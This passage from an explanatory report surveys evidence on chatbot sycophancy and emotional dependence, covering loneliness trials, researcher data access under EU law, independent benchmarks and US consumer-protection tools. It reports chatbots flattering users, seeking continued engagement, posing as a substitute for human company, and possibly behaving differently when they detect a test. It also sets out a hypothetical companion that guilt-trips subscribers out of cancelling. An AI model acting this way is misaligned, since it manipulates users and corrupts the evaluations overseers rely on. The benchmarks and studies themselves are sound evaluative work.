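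Heavy use was modestly linked to worse outcomes. The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and change in social contact was −0.22, so time spent accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. Participants who began with less social contact also used ChatGPT slightly more, so low social contact may have led to some of the heavier use. After four weeks, participants were less lonely on average but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

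The traffic data dates from late 2024, months before the flattering update. OpenAI does not appear to have published a repeat analysis covering April 2025, and nobody else can run one without its permission. However, the company has released the classifiers' instructions, which researchers can use on donated chats.

### Whether companions relieve loneliness

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) is the largest independent study to combine a survey of companion users with chats they donated. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and collected chats from 237 of them. Only 11.8 percent of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. But 51 percent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner", and 92.9 percent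 of the donors had at least one companionship conversation, so a survey that asked only about people's main reason would have missed most of the companionship use.

People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who disclosed more about themselves. This difference by disclosure appeared when the researchers identified companionship by people's stated purpose, but not when they used people's descriptions of the relationship. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being. Each person answered only once, so unhappy people may have been more likely to confide in a chatbot. The headline of Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests a causal effect that this design can't establish.

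The donated chats ran from November 2022 to January 2025, long enough for the product to change several times. Zhang and colleagues write that they could not determine whether Character.AI had changed its moderation rules or design in that period, or how any changes might have affected the chatbots.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's follow-up survey of Character.AI users, about a year after the first. The first survey had 1,182 people and the follow-up had 439. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The estimated effect of sustained engagement on well-being through time with others was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations. The follow-up measured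 engagement, time with others and well-being together, so it can't show which changed first.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a randomly chosen half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and lowered life satisfaction. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the experiment had 12,365 participants, and those assigned to the chatbots also ate more meals alone and saw less of their friends and family. They still rated the conversations as enjoyable.

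This is the strongest evidence of harm so far, because a trial of that size can detect an average effect of about 0.05 standard deviations if few people drop out. The researchers told participants to have the conversations, so the trial does not show what happens to people who seek out a companion themselves.

Smaller trials have found no harm and little benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to 10 minutes a day of either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The review also reports that the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so it doesn't contradict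 the French result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted another student became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive AI did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

The best evidence in favour of companions comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and other researchers. De Freitas also audited companion apps' farewells. In one of the paper's experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people felt less lonely after each session throughout a week. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. People also underestimated how much the companion would help, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

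Other support is weaker. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a benefit in a randomised study of 120 severely lonely students, who followed a detailed plan that included academic help. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though without a control group the pilot can't rule out other causes. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants, and the result was compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a large harm.

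Both sets of findings could be true, because a chatbot may ease loneliness for an hour each evening but increase it over a month if the user goes out less. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes this pattern in a study that combined two years of online data with interviews. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* covers a panel of 2,149 people in four countries who answered questions four times over a year. The comparison also matters, because a companion may relieve loneliness better than YouTube but less well than a fellow student.

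Based on the French trial, a regulator could reasonably ask companies for their own long-term data. But it could not use any of these studies to prove that a particular product had got worse. That would require comparing versions of the same chatbot, and nearly all of these studies compare chatbot users with other people.

### How Facebook's researchers lost access

Companies can end independent research as well as decline to help with it. In 2020, researchers at New York University built Ad Observer, a browser extension that let volunteers share the political ads Facebook showed them. That October, Facebook told the team to stop. In August 2021, it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others behind the NYU Ad Observatory project. Facebook said the extension broke its terms by collecting data, and cited its privacy obligations under a 2019 settlement with the FTC. Within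 days, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

Chat donation is open to the same objection. Zhang and colleagues had donors download their chats with a Chrome extension, and a company could decide that this breaks its terms. Using the product's own export function is safer, and EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their data.

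Many outsiders used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists used it to publish lists of the most popular posts. Meta stopped accepting new users in 2022 and shut the tool down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, admits approved academic and non-profit researchers but excludes most commercial newsrooms. Anyone monitoring drift through a tool owned by the company they are studying could also lose access halfway through a series of measurements.

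The disputed 2020 election studies came from a partnership with better safeguards than most. Meta worked with 17 outside academics, who took no money from the company and had the final say over their main papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. In one experiment, published in *Science* in July 2023, people who saw posts in chronological order for three months became no more or less polarised than people who kept Facebook's usual ranking. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the research trustworthy but argued that it should not be a model for future studies, because the academics' independence depended on Meta's permission.

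In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and other researchers pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, some of which it announced at the time. They found that users saw less untrustworthy news while the changes were in force. The "usual ranking" in the experiment was therefore different from the one people had before or afterwards. A chatbot trial could go wrong in the same way if the company changed the model halfway through, so researchers need a dated record of every change.

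### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European law now lets researchers get data without relying on a company's goodwill. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(4) requires these companies to give data to "vetted researchers" who study systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against those risks.

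An applicant must belong to a research organisation, such as a university, and be independent of commercial interests. The applicant must also disclose the project's funding, show that the data will be secure, request only the data the project needs and publish the results free of charge. The application goes to the Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the company has its EU base, which for OpenAI is Ireland. Researchers can also apply through their own country's coordinator, which gives an initial opinion. The Irish coordinator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, and the coordinator decides whether to agree.

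Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on a service, and it is open to more people, including researchers at non-profit groups. It helps with studying social media, where posts are public, but is of little use for chatbots because their conversations are private. Companies may also resist. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

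Researchers can't yet use Article 40 to get data from OpenAI. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The duties that come with this designation begin to apply in January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

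It is also unclear whether the designation covers ordinary conversations, because a user who talks about a divorce may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. OpenAI could therefore contest a request for emotional conversations.

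Companion apps such as Character.AI, which has 12 million users worldwide, are almost certainly too small to be covered. Companions inside Facebook or Instagram might be covered because both platforms are designated, but researchers would have to show that too.

Drift is not in itself a risk covered by the law, so researchers requesting data about it would have to cite one that is, such as serious harm to users' mental well-being. They would also have to request more than chats, and the EU's rules on the procedure include the results of A/B tests among the data they may seek.

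| Data to request | What it could show | How to protect users |
|---|---|---|
| A dated list of changes to models, system prompts and memory | Which change came just before a shift in behaviour | None needed, as it contains no user data |
| A/B test reports, with return rates and the decisions that followed | Whether the company knew that a more flattering version kept people longer | Totals for each group only |
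| Weekly rates of flattery and emotional reliance, all scored by one unchanged classifier | Whether behaviour changed, and when | Counts with a little random error added |
| Random samples of chats from before and after each major change | Whether the company's classifier can be trusted | Scoring inside a secure system that only the scores leave |
| Time spent per day by the same users, linked to surveys | Whether heavy users saw less of other people | Consent from each user |

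With this data, a university could go beyond proving drift and trace it to a decision, which academics otherwise can't do without a leak. But an application could take four months to produce any data, whereas OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days. The company also can't supply conversations it has deleted, so a researcher who suspects drift has reason to apply early.

### The privacy cost

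Privacy is a real reason for caution, though companies sometimes use it as an excuse. In the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, an academic's personality quiz had collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz but were friends of someone who had. Chats raise the same problem, because someone who confides in a companion also writes about a partner, a child or a colleague who has not consented.

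Chat logs are often more sensitive than anything on a public profile. Among the conversations in which Zhang and colleagues found high self-disclosure, 60.8 percent involved emotional distress and 18 percent suicidal thoughts. Removing names may not protect users' identities, since a long account of an illness and a divorce can still identify someone. Each extra copy can also leak or pass to a new owner. Character.AI's chat records, for example, may now be sold in bankruptcy.

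Researchers can reduce the privacy risk, but doing so usually weakens the evidence. Zhang and colleagues used a language model on their own servers to summarise each conversation, then sent only the summary to GPT-4o for classification. This works for identifying a chat's topic but would work badly for detecting sycophancy, because a summary that the chatbot "reassured the user" omits the wording needed to judge whether the reassurance was deserved. OpenAI's method, in which no person reads anything, protects users well, but it means nobody can notice when a joke or a piece of role-play is misclassified.

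Counts are much easier to protect than conversations. A company can use differential privacy, which adds random error to each published number so that nobody can tell whether a particular person was counted. If the share of users showing emotional attachment rose from 0.15 to 0.20 percent in a sample of a million, the count would go from 1,500 to 2,000, and a typical error of 10 people would barely affect it. Each release weakens the protection a little, so a weekly series needs more error per number than a single report.

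Researchers may have no acceptable choice but to keep the most sensitive material private. One of the 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The researchers have published their codes and tools but will not release the full chats, so other scientists can't rescore them to settle whether the sycophancy rate was 70 or 80 percent.

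## Independent benchmark groups

A public benchmark is a fixed test that a group applies in the same way to each model. Anyone with a modest budget can rerun one, whereas outsiders can't rescore chats that researchers have to keep private. University teams, small companies and individual programmers run the benchmarks for flattery and dependence. Some publish every transcript, so readers can check why a model scored as it did.

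### From a worry to a score

A benchmark group must first turn a worry, such as "chatbots are too agreeable", into behaviour that a judge can recognise. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of where sycophancy arises in training, used three existing benchmarks because each defines sycophancy differently. A model could do well on one and badly on the others. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. In the second, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which side of an argument the model supports. The third checks whether the model protects the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas.

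The group then writes scenarios that give the behaviour a chance to occur. Many groups have a second language model play the user, because a fixed script can't react to what the chatbot writes. ImpactBench, a benchmark from a team led by the MIT Media Lab, also gives its simulated user "anchors", which are goals to pursue at set points, such as mentioning a deadline. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, compared pairs of runs of the same scenarios. With anchors, one run covered a goal that the other missed in 6.1 percent of comparisons, compared with 18.9 percent without anchors. Finally, a language model marks each conversation against a rubric, and the group combines the marks into a total.

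Suppose a user tells two chatbots that they plan to put their savings into a friend's café and that their brother has called the plan reckless. Both chatbots call the idea exciting before they know anything about it. When the user insists that the brother is wrong, chatbot A gives way and suggests that he may be jealous, while chatbot B keeps asking about the café's accounts. When the user says goodnight, A says goodnight too, but B writes that it will be lonely and has one more thing to tell them.

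A judge marks each behaviour from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe), and the score is 100 × (1 − weighted average mark / 3).

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted agreement | 2 | 0 |
| Flattery | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping the user talking | 0 | 3 |
| Score if agreement has half the weight | 58 | 67 |
| Score if keeping the user talking has half the weight | 75 | 42 |

The other two behaviours each have a quarter of the weight. In the first case, A's average mark is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.25, which gives 58. Moving the heavier weight to a different behaviour reverses the ranking, even though both chatbots' responses stay the same.

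A model's rank on ImpactBench can depend on how the results are weighted. If every conversation counts equally, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second of ten models at avoiding harmful behaviour. ImpactBench draws its criteria from 26 smaller benchmarks, and if each of those counts equally instead, Luna falls to fourth. The right weighting depends on which harms people think matter most, so it can't be calculated.

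### Four benchmarks compared

Spiral-Bench, HumaneBench, EUDAIMONIA and ImpactBench all test for flattery or dependence, but they put models under different kinds of pressure. Paech's *Spiral-Bench* consists of 30 conversations in which one model plays a suggestible user for 20 turns and a judge logs risky and protective replies. Kirgis and colleagues later adapted this format.

HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes the benchmark's 800 scenarios, which include a teenager asking whether to skip meals and a person in a toxic relationship asking if they are overreacting. The benchmark tests each model on the scenarios three times: with no special instructions, with instructions to put human well-being first, and with instructions to disregard it.

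For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, for opening messages that had drawn a reply breaking one of their rules, such as those against flattering users or posing as a replacement for human company. They kept 322 of these messages and had models rewrite other messages into 647 more. Each of the 969 messages is paired with the rules it tends to make models break, giving 3,147 checks in total.

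ImpactBench is the largest of the independent benchmarks. It tests ten models on 809 criteria, each in three situations with both a teenage and an adult user, for a total of 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. The simulated user has a hidden aim of making the model fail.

| Benchmark | Judge | Score | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral-Bench | GPT-5 | Safety from 0 to 100 | GPT-5 87, DeepSeek-R1-0528 22.4 (August 2025) |
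| HumaneBench | Three models from different companies | From −1 to 1 for each principle | 4 of 15 models held up when told to disregard well-being (late 2025) |
| EUDAIMONIA | Claude Opus 4.6 | Share of checks violated; lower is better | Grok-4.7 13.8%, GPT-6-Astra 19.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 28.6% (September 2026) |
| ImpactBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | Share of tests passed, for good and bad behaviour separately | Harm avoided: GPT-5.6 Terra 68.4%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 29.8% (October 2026) |

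The Spiral-Bench scores come from The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* and describe models that companies have since replaced. They are still useful as history because they show how much scores could differ between models on sale in the same month.

HumaneBench is the benchmark most relevant to companion products because it tests models under different instructions, and the makers of these products use hidden instructions to shape a character. All 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria by default, and ForkLog reports that instructions to prioritise well-being improved their scores by 16 percent on average. When told to disregard well-being, 11 models became actively harmful, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. A companion company probably wouldn't write such a crude instruction, but the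 test shows how well a model would protect users if it did.

EUDAIMONIA gives the best picture of change between releases. In 19 months, xAI's Grok went from the highest violation rate, 67.3 percent for Grok-3, to the lowest. The Claude Opus models barely improved between February and September 2026, from 30.8 to 28.6 percent, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 broke fewer rules overall than its predecessor, but when users seemed to take it for a person, its rate of failing to tell them it was an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher. Extended reasoning before answering did not change Claude Opus 4.6's violation rate.

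On ImpactBench, models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 percent of tests and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1 percent. They did much worse on attachment, avoiding soliciting continued engagement in only 1.7 percent of the relevant tests, pet names and endearments in 13.3 percent, and excessive flattery in 36.7 percent. In one conversation, Gemini 3.7 Flash first distinguished its replies from human understanding. It described itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation" only after the user pressed it, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed this.

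The 1.7 percent pass rate represents one conversation out of 60 (six scenarios with each of ten models). That is enough to conclude that nearly all the models failed this test, but not to rank them. The criterion may also be broad. If the judge counts an ordinary closing offer of more help as soliciting engagement, most assistants will fail. EUDAIMONIA's equivalent rule covers only tactics that go beyond what the user asked for. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to recheck the rubric for another set of criteria, on intruding in users' planning, because no model passed any of those tests.

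These benchmarks are not fully independent of one another. Two of the researchers behind EUDAIMONIA also worked on ImpactBench, which includes criteria adapted from HumaneBench. On those criteria, models avoided the harmful behaviours in 34 percent of ImpactBench's tests, which seems to contradict HumaneBench's finding that models behave acceptably by default. But the two benchmarks use different models and scoring, and ImpactBench applies more pressure. Its simulated user persists for up to six turns, whereas HumaneBench's default test is a plain prompt.

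### Ratings for children

Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the Youth AI Safety Institute, rates the products that children use. Its testers open accounts as teenagers, talk to the app and assign it a risk level. In April 2025, working with Stanford researchers, it rated Character.AI, Replika and Nomi an "unacceptable" risk for anyone under 18. Parents can easily act on these ratings, which cover companion apps that most benchmarks leave out. The ratings are poor at detecting gradual change, because a product can become steadily more flattering without changing level. The before-and-after figures in the institute's October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT's teen mode are much more informative.

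KORA, a benchmark for risks to children, supplies 130 of ImpactBench's criteria. The ten models showed KORA's desirable behaviours in 73 percent of tests and avoided its harmful ones in 55.6 percent. Across all of ImpactBench, models avoided harm 2.7 points more often with teenagers than with adults. But they were 20 points less likely to give teenagers emotional support while avoiding language that builds dependence, such as claims of personal affection or of being the only one available to them.

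ImpactBench also publishes an "AI Nutrition Label" for the general public. One comparison gives GPT-5.6 Luna an overall B− and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+, on underlying scores of 0.71 and 0.69. But Claude has better grades for avoiding sycophancy and intimate behaviour, which a parent worried about attachment would probably care about more than the overall grade.

### What the scores leave out

Most of these scores come from testing models through the API, not from testing finished products. *Syco-bench*, a smaller set of four flattery tests, partly addresses this by running each model with and without the system prompt from its web interface, but it still leaves out memory and filters. Benchmark groups can fairly reply that every product built on a model uses that model, including products from other companies that license it.

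Independent benchmarks cover almost no companion apps. The EUDAIMONIA and ImpactBench results do not include Replika, Character.AI or Talkie, and companion apps rarely offer an API that outsiders could use to test them. EUDAIMONIA's rules would also need rewriting for these apps, because they set defaults that an informed adult may override, for instance by asking for role-play, and role-play is most of what companion apps sell.

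A benchmark's failure rate does not measure how often models cause harm. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* states that its scores do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues included a check only if at least one of three older models had failed it, and most of the simulated users applied strong pressure. Stress tests are still good for comparing models, because a sample of ordinary conversations would contain too few dangerous moments. But the tests are short, so they may miss problems that appear in longer conversations. Researchers at Stanford built DelusionEval from the chats of 18 real users and found that GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it was given more of the earlier conversation. They warn that even a strong score is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

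Both model judges and people make mistakes. When ImpactBench's own experts checked 87 of the judge's decisions, they agreed with 80.5 percent, disagreed with 6.9 percent and were unsure about the rest. A panel of 19 outside experts then reviewed 18 of the 809 criteria, and the judge matched the panel's majority in 83.3 percent of cases. Only four criteria had enough reviewers per conversation for a majority, so that figure probably rests on 36 conversations. On those four, agreement among the experts ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about whether a chatbot had helped someone learn.

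If a judge correctly classifies 83.3 percent of both good and bad conversations, a real 10-point rise in flattery appears as 10 × (0.833 + 0.833 − 1), or 6.7 points. The investigator needs roughly 1 / 0.667², or 2.25, times as many conversations to detect it. This error is tolerable as long as it stays the same from one test to the next, but changing the judge is riskier. On the *Alignment Leaderboard*, which tests 37 behaviours, three model judges scored the same 450 or so transcripts and gave averages of 4.06, 4.15 and 3.43.

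Judge models may also favour themselves or models from the same developer. GPT-5 judged Spiral-Bench and ranked first on it. GPT-5.6 Luna judged ImpactBench, where it and the related model Terra took the first two places. These rankings don't prove bias. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, each of the two human graders agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other human. Huang and colleagues checked for bias most directly, by rescoring their results with judges from OpenAI and Google. The ranking hardly changed, and their usual judge, a Claude model, had already placed Grok and GPT ahead of Claude.

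Flattery is harder to judge than most behaviours because praise is sometimes deserved. *Sycophantic Praise* measures praise against the quality of the work and what one could expect of the user, and finds that this method agrees with people far better than a general-purpose judge does. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, argue that existing benchmarks could push developers towards cold, dismissive chatbots, and they score sycophancy and lack of support separately. In one example, a team lead is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and wants help drafting a complaint. A model fails on sycophancy if it agrees, without evidence, that the delay was deliberate, and fails on support if it edits the complaint without acknowledging the user's frustration. Of the eight models they tested, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic but the worst at support, failing 26.4 percent of those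 tests.

### Gaming and money

Companies can train on a public test. Spiral-Bench's prompts and code have been online since 2025, and a developer could teach a model to handle its 30 openings without making it any safer elsewhere. EUDAIMONIA's messages became public in May 2026, four months before Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra came out and took the top two places. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested models on 229 longer conversations that they have not released. Grok-4.7 failed 20.1 percent of those checks and GPT-6-Astra 24 percent, again the two lowest rates, so their progress can't be explained by memorised answers alone. But both sets come from WildChat, and a company that trained on all of WildChat with the published rules in mind could improve on both. That might be fine if users got the same behaviour.

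A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. ImpactBench's designers added typing errors to the user's messages and checked transcripts for leaked instructions, but say they can't be certain how far the models realised they were being tested.

Benchmark groups need money and access, which the companies they score can provide. ImpactBench lists Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, as its supporter. Google gained no obvious advantage, since its two models came seventh and ninth of ten at avoiding harm, and anyone can read the transcripts. A funder could still influence which behaviours a group tests next, which readers can't check from the transcripts. Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI on guidance for families since 2024, yet its institute published a damaging assessment of ChatGPT's teen mode. Building Humane Technology plans to certify humane AI products,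 so it will need companies that want its certificate. Pressure can also come from the companies' opponents. Huang and colleagues disclose that lawyers involved in cases against chatbot companies gave some of the advice on their rules.

### How preference leaderboards reward flattery

LMArena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, has no rubric. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into ratings, using a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B is

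1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Suppose a company makes two versions of a model that differ only in flattery, and voters choose the flattering one 57 percent of the time. Under the formula, its rating is 400 × log₁₀(0.57 / 0.43), or about 49 points, higher. That difference can move a model up several places near the top of the table, where ratings are close together. It is realistic to assume that voters prefer flattery, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies more highly.

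Companies adapt models to LMArena's user votes. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation took second place. The version Meta actually released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. In November 2025, xAI announced that Grok 4.1 had reached first place. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.1 had a sycophancy rate of 19 or 23 percent, depending on the mode, compared with 7 percent for Grok 4. This is only one pair of models, and Grok 4.1 may have won votes for other reasons, but a leaderboard based on preference gave xAI no reason to see the increase as a problem.

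LMArena adjusts its ratings for length and formatting, which removes some easy ways to raise a rating. Flattery is harder to adjust for because it is part of what the reply asserts. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) criticises this kind of voting for unrepresentative samples and systematic gaming, and proposes taking account of who the voters are. A representative panel would be an improvement, but it would still reward flattery if most people like it. Because the votes reflect what people enjoy in a single exchange, they are a poor measure of sycophancy.

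### What laboratories publish about themselves

AI companies have the best data for measuring sycophancy, but their results are hard to compare. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to less than 6 percent. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that, in one of its sycophancy tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 10 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent.

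The tests had little in common, so comparing their results directly would misleadingly suggest that Claude was far worse. Anthropic had started its models partway through real conversations that an older model had handled badly, so to reply well, they had to contradict what "Claude" had just written. The same models did well in Anthropic's tests that began with a new conversation, so a company that publishes only this easier kind of test will look better than one that publishes both.

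In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported that all the models from both companies except OpenAI's o3 were sycophantic to some degree. Anthropic has also released Bloom, a tool that generates scenarios for a chosen behaviour and measures how often and how severely it occurs. Anthropic has published Bloom results for four behaviours on 16 models, and says the scores correlate strongly with its own staff's judgments. The code is public, so outsiders can run the same test without relying on Anthropic's numbers.

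Company scores may also fail to reflect the product people use. OpenAI writes in its safety report on GPT-5.5 Instant that it evaluates the base model without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT. Companies can also replace a test between releases, so that later scores can't be compared with earlier ones, and they decide whether to publish bad results. They sometimes do, as xAI did with Grok 4.1's higher sycophancy rate, but people who read the leaderboard could still miss it.

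### A benchmark that would detect drift

None of these benchmarks could reliably have caught the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which lasted little longer than a weekend. A group would have had to test ChatGPT itself during those few days and compare the results with earlier scores.

A benchmark for drift needs a fixed set of private scenarios. Reusing them also reduces the number needed, because the group can compare results for the same scenario across rounds. Suppose that between two rounds the responses to 10 percent of scenarios change from candid to flattering and 5 percent change the other way, so the rate of flattery rises by 5 percentage points. Detecting that rise would require about 7.84 × (0.10 + 0.05) / 0.05², or 470, scenarios. Separate samples would need 1,090 conversations per period to detect a rise from 20 to 25 percent. A set of 500 scenarios would therefore be enough for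 one behaviour.

Test scenarios are hard to keep private because the company receives each message as soon as a tester sends it. The group can reduce the risk by using ordinary consumer accounts, opting out of training and keeping the rubric secret. It could replace a fifth of the scenarios each year, after running the old and new ones together, and publish the retired ones for others to inspect. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the whole set at the start, so that it could later prove nobody had altered the scenarios to suit a result.

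The group should test the live apps, including companion products, on both new accounts and older ones that have built up a memory. Wang and colleagues operated chatbot websites at a pace of 150 prompts every three hours. At that pace, one account could complete 500 six-turn conversations in about two and a half days, which is practical once a month. Between full rounds, the group could run 50 conversations a day, which would take about six hours. By comparing the results with a well-measured baseline, it would usually detect a jump in flattery from 20 to 37 percent, the kind of sudden change that happened in April 2025. It would then run the full set to confirm the jump.

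The simulated user and the judge must also stay the same between rounds of testing. Most of the benchmarks described above run at least one of them on a company's servers, where the company can change or retire it. The group should use models whose weights it can store, and keep every transcript so that a later judge can rescore the whole series. It should also test one stored model that never changes, since any shift in that model's score would come from the test.

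With all this in place, a benchmark group could notice a change within days and prove it within about a week. To trace the change to a company decision, the group would also need dated records of when the company altered the model, system prompt, memory or filters. Few companies publish these in full. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, and daily scores would let outsiders check whether it does.

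## Consumer protection authorities and the power to demand documents

Consumer protection authorities can demand the dated records of changes that benchmark groups can only request from companies, and a court can enforce the demand if a company refuses. In the United States, the main authorities are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. Both enforce broad laws against deceptive and unfair business practices, most of them decades older than chatbots. They can act against a flattering chatbot only if flattery counts as a deceptive or unfair practice under those laws.

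### Deception and unfairness

The FTC Act has separate tests for deception and unfairness. A company deceives consumers if it makes a claim or omits information in a way that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false claim. Most states have similar laws.

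Suppose a companion app costs $10 a month and advertises "an honest friend who wants what's best for you". When a subscriber mentions cancelling, the character tells them nobody else has their depth and they have come too far to stop now. The company A/B tested this against a character that just explained how to cancel, and kept the flattering version because fewer people left.

| Element | Likely defence | Evidence to demand |
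|---|---|---|
| Deception: a misleading claim | "Honest friend" is a slogan that nobody takes literally | Advertising drafts, the system prompt and the A/B test report |
| Deception: the claim matters to consumers | People subscribe for fun, not for honesty | The company's surveys on why people subscribe |
| Unfairness: substantial injury | Users were glad they stayed | Billing records for each test group; surveys of the same users over time |
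| Unfairness: consumers can't reasonably avoid it | The cancel button works | Records of users who tried to cancel several times |
| Unfairness: benefits don't outweigh it | The character comforts people | Satisfaction and well-being results for the plain version |

Substantial injury is the hardest element to prove. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC wrote that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so an adult who has grown lonelier, or too sure of their own judgement, may not count as injured. Financial loss does count, and small losses can amount to substantial injury when many people suffer them.

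The A/B test could help estimate that loss. Say 200,000 subscribers start to cancel in a year, and 30 percent stay when shown the flattering character, compared with 20 percent when shown the plain one. Giving everyone the flattering character then keeps an extra 20,000 people. If each pays $10 a month for three more months, they spend $600,000 in total. The test report shows the difference in cancellations and the billing records show the extra months, but an outsider with a test account can see neither. The company could still answer that many of these people were glad they stayed, so an authority should also ask how many cancelled soon afterwards or requested a refund.

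The main difficulty in a deception case is finding a specific claim. US courts treat vague boasts as "puffery" that reasonable people don't rely on, and "an honest friend" might count as puffery. If the company had promised that its characters never try to stop anyone from cancelling, the test report would be enough to disprove it. A cautious company can reduce the risk by promising nothing, although the FTC can also treat a misleading omission as deception.

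Neither test requires an authority to show which manager made the decision. Internal documents still matter because they often contain the evidence of injury, and because some state laws impose penalties only for wilful violations.

A narrower federal law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires companies to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The law might apply to a companion product whose users have to get past a pleading character before they can cancel, but probably not to one that has a working cancel button in its settings and a character that sulks in the chat.

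### The FTC's orders to seven companies

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they run their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Character Technologies was the only specialist companion company to receive an order. The makers of Replika and Talkie did not receive one.

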